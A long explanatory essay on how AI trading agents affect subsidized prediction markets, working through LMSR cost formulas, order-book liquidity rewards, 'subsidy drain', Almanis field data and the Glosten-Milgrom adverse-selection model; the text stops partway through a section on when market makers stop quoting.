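# What happens to subsidized forecasting markets when AI trading agents participate

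## How forecasting markets work, who pays for them and who trades

A forecasting market, more often called a prediction market, is a market in contracts whose payout depends on a future event. The standard contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The University of Iowa opened the first modern electronic version, the Iowa Electronic Markets, in 1988. Most of its successors stayed small because of tight regulation and thin trading (Lux and Sapozhnikov, 2026, *The Wisdom of the Crowds*). Two companies, Kalshi and Polymarket, have since grown very large.

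In a subsidized forecasting market, a sponsor who wants to know how likely an event is puts up money, called the subsidy, for traders to win. The sponsor is paying for information. People who have it, or can find it, collect the subsidy by trading, and their trades move the price. AI programs can now collect the subsidy too, some by forecasting the event and others without forecasting it.

### Reading a price as a probability

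Suppose a contract that pays $1 if interest rates are cut trades at 75 cents. A trader who puts the chance of a cut at 85% expects to make 10 cents on each contract she buys. Another who puts it at 60% expects to make 15 cents on each "no" contract he buys at 25 cents. Bets on a cut push the price up and bets against it push the price down. If they balance at 75 cents, people usually read that price as a 75% chance of a cut.

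In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004), the economist Charles Manski objected that this reading had no theory behind it. He modeled traders who have fixed budgets and are indifferent to risk, so each stakes everything on whichever side looks underpriced. At 75 cents, a dollar buys one and a third "yes" contracts or four "no" contracts, and since the two kinds exist in equal numbers, three dollars must go into "yes" for every dollar in "no". If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, three quarters of the traders therefore think the chance is above 75%, but their average belief could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. At a price of 50 cents the range runs from 25% to 75%, and it narrows only as the price nears zero or a dollar.

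Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied to Manski by modeling more cautious traders. A common model of risk aversion implies that people stake in proportion to the gap between their belief and the price, and in that case the price equals the average belief. Under other standard attitudes to risk, with beliefs spread over ten percentage points, the price typically differed from the average belief by less than a percentage point. The gaps were largest with Manski's all-or-nothing bettors. On the eve of the 2004 US election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents while polls found that 62% of the public expected him to win. Every pattern of beliefs that Wolfers and Zitzewitz fitted to those two facts had an average close to 55%. They conceded that prices near the middle of the range are the easy case for their argument.

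A sponsor may not care much about the average belief anyway. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a blog post replying to Manski, argues that the case for these markets rests on how well prices predict events, which his argument does not affect. In Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, the price weights each belief by the money behind it. They thought this might improve the forecast if accurate traders grow richer over time. A well-funded program that trades around the clock carries a lot of weight, and whether it deserves that weight depends on how it made its money.

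### Order books and automated market makers

An order book is a list of traders' standing offers to buy and sell. Kalshi's *Makers and Takers* calls a trader who places an offer that waits on the list a maker, and one who accepts such an offer a taker. If the best offer to sell is at 77 cents and the best offer to buy is at 74, someone who wants to trade immediately pays 77 to buy or accepts 74 to sell. Makers profit from that gap, but they lose money when better-informed traders accept their mispriced offers. No house takes the other side, so trading is impossible when there are no offers on the list.

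An automated market maker is a formula backed by a fund. It always quotes a price, even on a question nobody has looked at for a month, and it takes the other side of every trade. Each purchase raises the price and each sale lowers it. The larger the fund, the more a trader has to spend to move the price. The fund loses money because the formula keeps offering trades to people who have just read the answer in the news.

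Kalshi runs an order book. Polymarket began with an automated market maker and switched to an order book in late 2022. Parshant (2025), in a master's thesis, compared how the two designs treat the people who supply the money. Posting offers on the order book paid significantly better. With the automated market maker, losses offset most of the potential profit because one side of every contract ends up worthless. Suppliers adapted by adding money just in time for trades and withdrawing it before the event resolved. This made sense for them, but a sponsor who wants a useful price in the last days would have to leave the money in.

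Automated market makers survive mainly on smaller sites. Manifold, where people bet a play currency called mana, uses one backed by a pool of mana for each market. Omen, a blockchain-based market, also uses one, according to *The Rise of AI Agents in Prediction Markets* by Gnosis, the organization that first developed Omen. Omen's successor, Presagio, launched in 2024 with AI forecasting agents as its main selling point.

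### Why somebody has to be willing to lose

Whatever one trader wins on a contract, another loses, and fees make the traders' combined return slightly negative. This is a problem for a market made up only of people who want to profit. In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved that new private information cannot produce a single trade if four conditions hold. Traders have already made every exchange worth making for other reasons, such as insurance. They agree on how to interpret evidence, they dislike risk, and they all know that every trader is rational (and know that the others know it, and so on). Trade fails under these conditions because someone's willingness to take the other side of a bet is evidence that the bet is a bad one.

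In their worked example, two traders consider an even-money bet of one dollar on some event. There are five possible states of the world, and the true one is the third. The first trader can tell only that the state is the third or fourth, and so gives the event a two-thirds chance. The second can tell only that it is the second or third, and gives the event a one-third chance. The first therefore wants to bet on the event and the second wants to bet against it. Then the first trader considers when the second would accept. In the first state, the second trader would know that the event is likely and would refuse. So if the first trader had narrowed things down to the first or second state, an acceptance would mean it was the second, where the first trader would probably lose. The first trader should therefore refuse in both of those states. The same reasoning from the other side rules out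 a bet in the fourth and fifth states. Both traders would accept only in the third state, where the event has exactly a 50% chance. Each trader initially seemed to have a two-thirds chance of winning, but after this reasoning anyone even slightly averse to risk would refuse the bet.

People do trade in real markets, so some of the assumptions must be false. Some trades come from noise traders, whose orders carry no information about the outcome. Wolfers and Zitzewitz sketch a market in which everybody holds the same belief and bets only for the "action", and they suggest this may accurately describe some low-stakes markets. Other trades come from hedgers. A firm that a new regulation would hurt can buy contracts that pay if the regulation passes, and accept a small expected loss as the price of insurance. But Lux and Sapozhnikov report that speculation drives most of the volume and that many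 markets are too thin for serious hedging. People also trade because they disagree about what the evidence means.

A big football match attracts many people willing to lose a little money. An obscure question about next year's export rules probably attracts very few, so informed traders, those with a better estimate than the current price, have nobody to win from. A sponsor can provide the money for them to win. In Milgrom and Stokey's model, traders refuse an offer because it suggests that the other side has better information. An automated market maker accepts the trade anyway and adjusts its price afterward.

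### The forms a subsidy takes

The classic way to subsidize a forecasting market is to fund an automated market maker, a formula that sets prices. The sponsor expects to lose money, up to a cap, to better-informed traders. The best-known design, the economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), fixes the largest possible loss in advance. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu, 2026) calls such losses "the inevitable cost of subsidizing price discovery" and works out how a designer can spread them over different prices and over the life of a market. On Manifold, any user can subsidize a question by adding mana to its pool.

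Order-book exchanges instead pay traders for making offers. Under Kalshi's *Liquidity Incentive Program*, which runs to January 1, 2027 unless the company changes it sooner, each eligible market carries a reward of $1 to $1,000 a day. Kalshi takes a snapshot of the order book every second and scores the standing offers by their size and how close they are to a reference price. It then divides the reward among traders in proportion to their scores, whether or not anyone accepts their offers. In Kalshi's example, a trader earns 20% of the total score over a period with a $100 reward. Kalshi pays out only $80 of it because a fifth of the snapshots lacked enough offers on both sides, so the trader gets $16.

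Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* work similarly, but Polymarket samples offers once a minute and strongly favors those near the market's midpoint. If the cut-off is three cents from the midpoint, an offer one cent away scores four times as much as an offer of the same size two cents away. Gemini's *Liquidity Rewards Program* also pays daily for offers that may never execute. Kalshi has a second scheme, the *Liquidity Provider Program*, for firms that sign a market-maker agreement. These firms bid in an auction, each naming the lowest payment it would accept to keep up the required offers.

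None of these programs bases its payments on whether a price is accurate. An exchange presumably wants busy markets and the resulting fees, so its payments are a subsidy in a looser sense than the sponsor's. Traders can also game these programs. According to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (2026), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these exchanges in the United States, expects exchanges to work out what behaviour each reward encourages. It also recommends that they look for wash trading, in which a trader trades with herself to collect rewards.

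Among large order-book markets, Polymarket comes closest to offering a true sponsor's subsidy. TradeInformer's *What are Sponsor Rewards on Polymarket and how do they work?* describes a feature that lets any user add to the rewards on a chosen contract. Someone who deposits $1,000 and sets a limit of $100 a day pays market makers for ten days and gets nothing back. TradeInformer assumes that sponsors will mostly be traders with a large position in a market with little trading. A research institute that wanted a better price on a policy question could use the same feature, but its money would reward people for posting offers and only indirectly for being well informed.

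Winnings on Manifold are in mana, the site's play money, so a sponsor can fund a market at little real cost, and traders take part largely for reputation and enjoyment. Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* explains that Metaculus, a forecasting site that runs on points, treats each forecast partly as a bet with the house, so the first person to forecast on a question can still win something. A sponsor can also replace trading with a prize pool, a fixed sum that forecasters share according to their accuracy. Manski's paper ends with a similar idea, which is to survey people who may know the answer and pay them by a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities.

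### Two kinds of AI trader

The term "AI trading agent" covers both execution bots and LLM forecasters, and one program can do both jobs. An execution bot earns money without forecasting. It might find that "yes" costs 47 cents and "no" costs 51, buy both for 98 cents, and collect a dollar whatever happens. It might also accept an outdated offer half a second before its owner withdraws it, or post offers all day to earn rewards. An LLM forecaster is a large language model, usually with search tools, that reads about the question and estimates a probability. If it estimates 60% and the contract costs 45 cents, it buys. Over many such trades, it profits only if its estimates are better than the prices.

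The difference between forecasters and execution bots matters a lot to a sponsor. A forecaster that profits over many questions has generally made prices more accurate. An execution bot can also help, by keeping related prices consistent or letting people trade cheaply, but it can earn a lot in a market where nobody learns anything new about the event.

Ordinary customers can now use automated programs to trade in these markets. On September 23, 2026, the investing app Public announced agents that trade Kalshi contracts. The customer describes a strategy in plain language, the AI turns it into fixed rules, and once the customer approves them, the agent can trade only within those rules (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). Such an agent is closer to an execution bot than to a forecaster, because any view of the event behind its trades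 comes from the customer. Manifold also allows bots and labels their accounts as bots.

Olas' *Prediction Trader is Now Omenstrat* (2026) dates the company's trading agent on Omen to 2023 and counts 13 million transactions across its network of prediction agents, 10 million of them between agents. Olas also runs agents that create the markets and put in the first money, so programs both provide the subsidy and trade against it. The counts are the vendor's own, as figures on automated trading in this field often are, and they don't show how much money changed hands.

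### The size of the market in late 2026

Estimates of total volume go out of date within months. In May, Lux and Sapozhnikov, relying on the trading firm FalconX, estimated volume at nearly $64 billion for 2025 and projected $325 billion for 2026. Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026), an AI-written news item, cites the investor a16z crypto for a figure of $123.6 billion in October alone, up 58% from September. This figure deserves some caution because it comes from an investor and is notional, which usually means that it counts each contract at its full $1 payout, whatever the buyer paid. Still, it implies about $78 billion for September, which fits with ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026). That report covers one week late in September and attributes about four fifths of the trading to Kalshi.

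Very little of this trading is on questions that a government or research funder would pay to have answered. Lux and Sapozhnikov estimate that sports make up about 90% of volume. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, a Pew Research Center analysis (Radde, 2026), found that $2.7 billion was traded on the 2026 elections, compared with $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections. The big exchanges have the richest records of AI trading, but they are order books with many traders willing to lose money and little sponsor money. Applying their lessons to a small subsidized market therefore requires an extra inference.

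A sponsor who funds such a market today would want to know which traders end up with the subsidy, and whether those traders did anything for it that would not have happened anyway. The sponsor would also want to know what happens to the human traders, who supply both the mistakes that others profit from and some knowledge that no program can look up. Another question is whether a price set mostly by machines still contains anything the sponsor could not have learned by asking one of the machines for a few dollars.

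## What the sponsor's subsidy pays for

A sponsor's spending is fairly easy to trace in the LMSR, Hanson's market maker with a capped loss. The formula fixes in advance what a trader earns for each change in the price, so anyone can divide the sponsor's spending among the trades and ask whether the sponsor needed what each one supplied. Order-book rewards don't allow this, because they pay people for posting offers. The calculations below assume an LMSR with no fees and a yes-or-no question.

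### The formula and its cap

Hanson started from scoring rules, which are formulas for paying a single forecaster. The forecaster reports a probability for each outcome, and the sponsor later pays an amount that depends on the probability reported for what actually happened. Under the logarithmic rule, the payment is a constant plus b times the logarithm of that probability, and honest reporting earns the most on average. When several forecasters report different probabilities, the sponsor has to combine them. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) proposed that forecasters take turns with one scoring rule. Anyone may replace the current report if they agree to pay the previous forecaster what the rule owes for it. The sponsor then owes money only to the final forecaster.

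Traders never need to see any of this. They see a price and they buy contracts. Suppose they have so far bought q₁ "yes" contracts and q₂ "no" contracts. The market maker keeps a running total, the cost function:

C = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A purchase costs whatever it adds to C. For a very small purchase, the price of a "yes" contract is

e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

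and "no" costs the rest of the dollar. The sponsor chooses b, the liquidity parameter. If b is 100, buying ten "yes" contracts moves the price from 50 cents to 52.5. If b is 1,000, the same purchase moves it by a quarter of a cent.

If the market opens with equal prices on n outcomes, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln n, which is $69.31 for a yes-or-no question with b at 100. If the opening prices are unequal, the maximum loss is b × ln(1/p_min), where p_min is the lowest opening price. These limits are the LMSR's version of a general bound in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (2016). *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) points out that the loss stays bounded even if the traders know the answer perfectly. The most they can do is push the price of the right answer to a dollar.

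One LMSR can also cover several questions and every combination of their answers. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations, so the sponsor can lose at most b × ln 1,024, or $693, which is ten times the maximum for one question. Hanson showed that the expected cost is also no higher than that of running a separate market for each question. However, keeping all the prices consistent takes more computing.

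### One market, trade by trade

Suppose a sponsor wants to know whether a government will tighten its export rules this year, and opens an LMSR market at 50% with b = 100. Someone with all the evidence anyone has would put the chance at 90%. An AI trading agent reads the public record and estimates 80%. A freight broker has heard from several clients that officials are already drafting the new licences, and she estimates 90%. Amounts below are in dollars, rounded to the nearest ten cents.

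The AI gets there first. To move the price from 50 cents to 80, it buys 138.6 "yes" contracts for 91.6. If the rules tighten, it makes 47.0, and if they don't, it loses the whole 91.6. Since the chance is really 90%, trades like this one earn 33.1 on average. (By the AI's own estimate of 80%, the trade is worth only 19.3. The rest is good luck, because the broker's evidence happens to point the same way. Had it pointed to 70%, the AI's average would have been 5.4.)

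The broker then buys 81.1 contracts for 69.3, which moves the price to 90 cents. She makes 11.8 if she wins and loses 69.3 if she doesn't, so her expected profit is 3.7.

Both results follow from one rule. A trader who moves the price of "yes" from p to r earns b × ln(r/p) if the event happens and b × ln((1−r)/(1−p)) if it doesn't. These logs add up across trades, so moving the price from 50% to 80% and then to 90% costs the sponsor the same as moving it straight from 50% to 90%. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) uses this to show that the sponsor's total payment depends only on the opening and final prices, not on how many traders took part.

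The average bill comes from weighting the two possible payments by the closing price, assuming that the closing price is right. The result is b times a quantity known as relative entropy, or KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(r, p) = r × ln(r/p) + (1−r) × ln((1−r)/(1−p))

*LOPMM* (2026) derives this for any opening price. For a market that opens at 50% and closes at 90%, D is 0.368, so the sponsor expects to spend 36.8 of the possible 69.3. *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (2015) gives a similar formula for each trader's share. A trader's expected profit is b times the amount by which the trade reduces the distance from the right probability to the price. The AI's trade reduces b times that distance from 36.8 to 3.7, so its expected profit is 33.1.

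The AI takes nine tenths of the money for making only three quarters of the correction, because relative entropy grows roughly with the square of a gap. The early, easy part of a correction is therefore worth far more than the last part. The broker also has to risk 69.3 to earn her 3.7. A person who knows something the AI doesn't, but only enough to shift the estimate by ten points, may reasonably decide that trading isn't worth the trouble.

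If trading stays open until the government announces its decision, the first person to trade on the announcement pushes the price from 90 cents to a dollar or to zero. That trader makes 10.5 if the answer is "yes" and 230.3 if it is "no", because the price was so far off. The probability-weighted average is 32.5, which added to the earlier 36.8 brings the sponsor's total loss to 69.3. A market that opens at 50% and runs until the answer is public costs the sponsor this amount whatever the answer is.

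AI agents can't raise the sponsor's cost in a market that stays open through the announcement. Traders would collect the full subsidy without them, so the agents change only who collects it and how early the price moves. If the market closes before the announcement, better traders raise the cost because the closing price ends up further from 50%, but the sponsor gets a better forecast for the extra money.

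### Opening at the machine's forecast

Hanson advised sponsors to open the market at their own best estimate, since this minimizes the expected cost. In 2003 a sponsor with an obscure question often had no estimate much better than a shrug. Today the sponsor can ask a language model before the market opens, for a few dollars. (How good such forecasts are is the subject of a later section.)

The formula in *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* sets the opening price with one extra parameter, which works like a stock of contracts that nobody paid for. With b at 100, opening at 80% means starting the count at 138.6 "yes" contracts, the same number the AI bought in the example. The price is then already where the AI would have moved it, so the AI has no reason to trade.

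| Average payment | Market opens at 50% | Market opens at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| To the AI, for moving the price to 80% | 33.1 | 0 |
| To the broker, for moving it to 90% | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| To the first trader on the announcement | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| Total | 69.3 | 36.2 |
| Largest possible loss | 69.3 | 160.9 |

If the market closes before the announcement, the sponsor pays 3.7 instead of 36.8 for the same final price. But if the market opens at 80% and the rules stay as they are (bottom row), traders can push "no" from 20 cents to a dollar. The sponsor would then lose 160.9, and has to hold that much in reserve. An opening price of 99% would require a reserve of 460.5.

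The sponsor should usually expect to lose less than the full reserve. Hanson also calculated an upper limit on the sponsor's average loss, assuming that the opening price is a fair estimate and that traders eventually learn the answer. For the LMSR, this limit is b times the entropy of the opening price, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is. The limit is 69.3 at an opening price of 50%, 50.0 at 80% and 5.6 at 99%. An opening price closer to 0% or 100% therefore lowers the limit on the average loss but raises the worst-case loss.

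A sponsor who opens the market at the AI's forecast takes on the profits and losses the AI would have made by trading on it, so the subsidy's cost depends on how accurate the forecast is. Suppose the broker's evidence had pointed the other way, to a chance of 30%. In a market that opened at 50%, the AI would have pushed the price up to 80% and lost about 50 on average, and the broker would have earned about 58 by bringing it down to 30%. The sponsor would have paid only the difference, about 8. In a market that opened at 80%, the sponsor would have paid the full 58.

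A forecast is worth buying if it costs less than it saves the sponsor. If b is 100 and events that the model rates at 80% happen about 80% of the time, opening the market at 80% rather than 50% saves the sponsor an average of 19.3 dollars per question. That is also what the AI would have expected to earn by its own estimate. The forecast is therefore worth buying if the model costs two dollars per question to run, but not if it costs fifty.

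The sponsor could also spend the savings on a larger reward for the broker. With an opening price of 80% and b at 1,000, her ten-point correction earns about $37 instead of $3.70, and the sponsor's average bill up to that point is about the same as in the original market. But the sponsor could then lose as much as $1,609. A government department could probably absorb that loss on one question, but a small research funder running two hundred questions might find it harder, at least if the machine's errors tend to go in the same direction.

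### What counts as subsidy drain

Subsidy drain is the part of the subsidy that pays for information the sponsor could have had free or soon would have had. The LMSR allows an exact definition. Let p be the opening price, m the forecast that a cheap model would have given the sponsor at the time, and r the price just before the answer becomes public. If r is the best available forecast, the drain is on average

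b × [D(r, p) − D(r, m)] + b × [entropy of r]

minus whatever the model would have cost. The first part pays for public analysis that a machine could have done. The last part pays for speed, and it drops out if the market closes before the announcement. In the example the two come to 33.1 and 32.5, or 65.6 of the 69.3, before subtracting the few dollars for the model. Private knowledge gets 3.7, which is about a twentieth of the money.

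The definition of drain depends on what the money buys, regardless of who receives it. If the broker trades before the AI, she moves the price from 50% to 90% herself and expects to earn the full 36.8. The drain is still 33.1, because the sponsor could have opened the market at 80%. The order matters a great deal to the broker, though. Before AIs traded in these markets, the sponsor's overpayment for easy analysis was also the main reason for someone like her to take part. When an AI trades on the easy analysis first, her expected reward drops by nine tenths, even though her knowledge is worth just as much to the sponsor.

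*lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes b, the subsidy parameter of the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), as the price of a unit of information about the question. Learning a fact raises a trader's expected profit by b times the mutual information between the fact and the outcome, which is how much the fact reduces uncertainty about the outcome on average. With natural logarithms and b set to 100, one bit costs 69.3 units of the market's currency. The post suggests that a sponsor should lower b once a key piece of information becomes public, because the sponsor now gets it for free.

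The difficulty is that the subsidy pays the same for public information as for private information. Suppose the broker has no private sources, and her evidence is a ministry press release published at noon. She reads it a few seconds before anyone else, moves the price from 80% to 90%, and expects the same profit of 3.7, although the sponsor could have read the release at 12:05. The two trades look identical in the market's records, so only someone who knows when the evidence became public could tell which was worth paying for. Even that person would have to judge whether the warning came early enough to be useful, since a customs agency can use a month's warning about export rules but only traders can use ten seconds' warning.

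Dudík, Frongillo and Vaughan (2014), in *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information*, tried to build this distinction into the market maker. They were worried about "just-in-time arbitrage", in which traders close to the source of some news take a guaranteed profit before the price can adjust. On a single question, a sponsor can prevent this by closing the market in time, as discussed in a later section. But one of their examples is a market on all 98 events of the 2014 Winter Olympics, where it would be unreasonable to close the whole market each time somebody wins a medal.

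One design swaps the cost function just before a scheduled announcement. After the swap, a trader who knows only the announced result can't profit from it, at least in many kinds of market, and a trader who knows something else earns as much as before. The sponsor's maximum loss doesn't change. In a second design, the reward for one piece of information shrinks over time. This suits a question such as whether unemployment will fall below a certain level by December, since a government has less and less ability to change the answer as December approaches. Both designs need a timetable of announcements, so they work for statistics and elections but not for unexpected events. Neither affects the 33.1 in the example, because an AI that reads old public documents isn't reacting to an announcement.

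### Noise traders and the bots that follow them

The example so far has no noise traders. The LMSR doesn't need them because the sponsor's money provides the winnings. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, gives this as one reason for choosing Hanson's LMSR for an experiment. In most other models of trading, informed traders also need noise traders to disguise their trades.

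Noise traders' losses go back into the market maker's fund. Suppose the price is 90%, which is the correct probability, and someone bets against export controls only because they dislike them, until the price falls to 70%. On average, that trader loses 11.6 to the fund. If the market closed then, the sponsor would have spent 25.2 instead of 36.8, but the forecast would be worse.

More likely, a bot notices the drop and buys until the price is back at 90%. The bot expects to earn 11.6, and the sponsor's bill returns to 36.8. The bot's profit therefore comes entirely from the noise trader rather than the subsidy, and the sponsor pays nothing extra to have the price corrected. The noise trader would have been in the same position without the bot.

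The bot doesn't need an opinion about export rules to do this. It can assume that sudden moves are mistakes, but it will tend to lose money when a move is justified. If the broker moves the price from 80% to 90% and the bot pushes it back to 80%, its expected loss is 3.7, and she can buy again and expect to earn another 3.7. A bot that kept doing this would keep losing money to her, though its owner would presumably notice.

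A sponsor can't count on noise traders to offset much of its loss, particularly when another market covers the same event. *Who Aggregates Information?* (Zang, Andrade and Nakajima, 2026) models an LMSR that runs alongside an order book. In the model, market makers on the order book avoid losing to better-informed traders by quoting outside the range of prices that news could produce. Informed traders go to the LMSR instead, which has to trade with them at the price its formula sets. Some uninformed demand also reaches the LMSR and offsets part of its loss. This result is theoretical. The paper's trading records come from Polymarket's order book, so they can't be used to test how traders would choose between the two markets.

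### The running cost of being slow

Financial economists have studied the same kind of loss on cryptocurrency exchanges. Many of these exchanges use automated market makers, known as pools, and a pool's price changes only when somebody trades with it. If the price on a big exchange moves first, arbitrageurs can trade against the pool's old price until the two prices match. *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues, 2022) measures the pool's loss by comparing it with an imaginary portfolio that makes all the same trades at the big exchange's prices. The imaginary portfolio always does at least as well as the pool, and the gap between them is called loss-versus-rebalancing. It grows faster when prices are volatile and when the pool offers to trade larger amounts near the current price.

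Moallemi and colleagues later applied the idea to forecasting markets. They assume that the fair probability drifts continuously as news arrives and ends at zero or one, and that traders immediately bring the market maker's price into line with it. For an LMSR, the value of the fund at any moment is then b times the entropy of the current price, and the expected loss per unit of time works out as

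b × variance / (2 × p × (1−p))

where the variance is that of the fair probability over the same unit of time. With b at 100, news that moves the probability by five points costs the sponsor about 50 cents if the price is near 50%. Near 90%, news of the same size costs about $1.40. Five points means more when there are only ten left.

Over the life of a market, these small losses add up to b times the entropy of the opening price, matching Hanson's figure of 69.3 for a market that opens at 50%. With the newer work, a sponsor can also estimate roughly when the money will go and, by changing b as the date approaches, spend less of it in the final days, when the news is about to come out anyway. Moallemi and colleagues derive schedules for doing this when a market maker's losses are proportional to the fund's value. Their theory gives the cost of each correction but doesn't address whether the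 correction was useful to the sponsor.

Milionis and colleagues distinguish two ways in which arbitrageurs make money from a pool. In rebalancing arbitrage, the outside price moves and the arbitrageur brings the pool's price up to date at the pool's expense, as the trader who reads the noon press release does. In reversion arbitrage, a noise trader pushes the pool's price away from the outside price and the arbitrageur, like the bot in the earlier example, pushes it back. Loss-versus-rebalancing includes only the arbitrageur's gains from rebalancing arbitrage.

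Unlike a cryptocurrency pool that trades ether, a market on an obscure forecasting question has no large outside exchange where anyone can look up the current price. A program therefore can't profit just by copying quickly, and has to get its estimate from the news or a model. If Kalshi or Polymarket lists the same question, copying becomes possible, and a sponsor who still runs a separate LMSR is paying traders to copy a price that is already public.

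### Who collected the subsidy on Almanis

The best field evidence on who earns the money in an LMSR comes from Almanis, a forecasting site that the Australian company Dysrupt Labs ran from December 2015 to May 2017. Its 2,770 users forecast questions about politics, economics, medicine and technology. Traders started with 1,000 points, and the liquidity parameter b was 150. The company subsidized the markets, paying traders roughly £70,000 over the period based on how many points they gained. The traders were people, though, and the data predate today's language models by several years.

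Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues (2022), in *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets*, examined whether prices on Almanis were good because everyone contributed a little or because a few people knew a lot. They couldn't observe what anyone knew, so they looked at how people traded. In an LMSR, the price at which a trader stops buying is a decent estimate of what she believes. If she has a view of the right price and others later move the price away from it, she should trade to push it back. For each trader in each market, they tested whether the direction and size of a trade depended on how far the price had moved since that trader's last trade. They labelled traders who reliably pushed the price back "price-sensitive".

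The method doesn't guarantee that these traders are right, since someone who was stubbornly wrong would show the same pattern. So the researchers checked whether the trades improved the price. They measured the chance that a price from a market that ended in "yes" is higher than a price from a market that ended in "no". In trades made more than a month before a market's activity ended, price-sensitive traders raised this chance by about 3.8 percentage points, while everyone else lowered it by about 1.2. The difference was wider for bigger trades.

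Few traders were price-sensitive. The 152 markets with enough activity to analyze had an average of about three each, or 7.3% of the people who traded, and one market in seven had none. These traders still made about 29% of all trades. In the published version, Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues (2024) report that they earned, on average, more than a theoretical minimum for informed traders, while the others did not. Most participants on Almanis were therefore acting more or less like the noise traders in the example, and the informed minority won some of its money from them and the rest from the sponsor.

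The price-sensitive minority usually changed from market to market. Even the person who qualified most often did so in 64 markets and failed to in another 42. This fits the idea that people know about particular subjects, and it is a problem for a sponsor who hopes to find the good forecasters once and pay only them. A market doesn't require the sponsor to know in advance who is informed, which Bossaerts and colleagues consider its main advantage over averaging people's forecasts.

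They found the same difference between the two groups' trades in four sets of LMSR markets on whether published scientific experiments would replicate. On Almanis, forecasts were more accurate in markets with two or more price-sensitive traders than in markets with one or none, but in the replication markets the relationship was reversed. Their explanation is that a trader can show the pattern only by returning several times to a price that is wrong. If prices become accurate quickly, informed traders have no reason to keep returning, and the method doesn't detect them. The method might therefore fail to distinguish a market where AI agents correct every error within a minute from a market with no informed traders.

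Some participants found they could make money more easily by opening several accounts and trading among them until one account held all the points and could claim a large share of the month's payout. The operators removed the participants they caught. The LMSR's cap limits what traders can take from the market maker, but these participants wanted the starting points that came with each new account and the cash prize at the end of the month. A program can open accounts with much less work than a person can.

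The Almanis data can't be used to determine how much of the subsidy was drain, because the method doesn't distinguish traders with private knowledge from those who read public material skilfully. Bossaerts and colleagues state explicitly that an informed trader may be either. In 2016 a sponsor had little reason to care about the difference, since good analysts were hard to find and the market was a reasonable way to hire one. If a language model can now do much of that analyst's work for a few dollars, a similar payout today would buy much less information that the sponsor couldn't get elsewhere.

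## How better-informed traders raise the cost of trading

In an LMSR market, a sponsor has agreed to cover losses to better-informed traders. A market maker on an order book trades with her own money, so she has to recover those losses by widening the gap between her buying and selling prices. Noise traders then pay more to trade, even if they never trade with an informed trader.

Economists call the market maker's problem adverse selection. Traders choose when to accept her offers, and they are most eager to accept when her price is wrong.

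### The break-even gap

*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) provides the standard model of this problem. Traders arrive one at a time, and each can buy one contract, sell one or leave. The market maker can't tell who is informed, and competition with other makers keeps her expected profit at zero. Glosten and Milgrom call the informed traders insiders, but note that an insider could simply be someone unusually good at processing public information, a description that fits an LLM forecaster well.

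Take a yes-or-no contract that everyone initially values at 50 cents. A share m of arriving traders is informed, and an informed trader's evidence points to the right answer with probability q. The rest buy or sell on a coin toss. If the event is going to happen, the next arrival buys with probability mq + (1−m)/2. If it isn't, the probability is m(1−q) + (1−m)/2. These add up to one and the two cases are equally likely, so by Bayes' rule a purchase raises the chance of the event to

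1/2 + m(q − 1/2)

The maker has to charge at least this much, or she will expect to lose money on the sale. By the same reasoning, the most she can pay a seller is 1/2 − m(q − 1/2). The gap between her two prices, usually called the spread, is therefore m(2q − 1).

Suppose q is 0.8. If one arrival in ten is informed, the maker sells at 53 cents and buys at 47, a gap of 6 cents. An informed buyer gains 27 cents on average and a noise trader loses 3, so the maker breaks even because there are nine noise traders for every informed one. If half of arrivals are informed, the maker sells at 65 cents and buys at 35, a gap of 30 cents, and each noise trader loses 15 cents on average on a contract worth 50.

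The gap narrows as the maker learns from trades. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 3* gives an example in which half the traders are informed and always right. The maker starts by selling at 75 cents and buying at 25. After a trader buys from her, she sells at 90 and buys at 50.

A larger share of informed traders therefore makes trading more expensive at first but helps the market maker learn the answer sooner. In one of Glosten and Milgrom's examples, where insiders know the answer for certain, their formula implies that the maker needs about 230 trades to become 99% sure when a tenth of traders are insiders, and about 57 when a fifth are. Doubling the share of insiders roughly doubles the gap between the maker's buying and selling prices at any given level of uncertainty, but cuts the number of trades needed by three quarters. If enough people trade, the average gap over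 the whole period is lower with more insiders. But many obscure forecasting questions never attract 230 trades, so their traders may face only the higher initial costs.

### When makers stop quoting

In this version of the model, the maker can always set prices that let her break even. Noise traders buy at any price, so she can widen the gap between her prices until informed traders have nothing to gain. When q is 0.8, she never needs to charge more than 80 cents.

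A market maker can stop quoting altogether only if noise traders care about the price. Suppose the most they will pay above the fair price varies evenly from zero to 20 cents. When the maker raises her price to cover her losses, some of them leave, and she has to recover those losses from fewer people. If 20% of potential traders are informed, she breaks even by selling at 60 cents and buying at 40, but half of the noise traders have left. Above about 21%, she can't break even at any price. Widening the gap further would lose her more money from departing noise traders than it would bring in, so she stops quoting.

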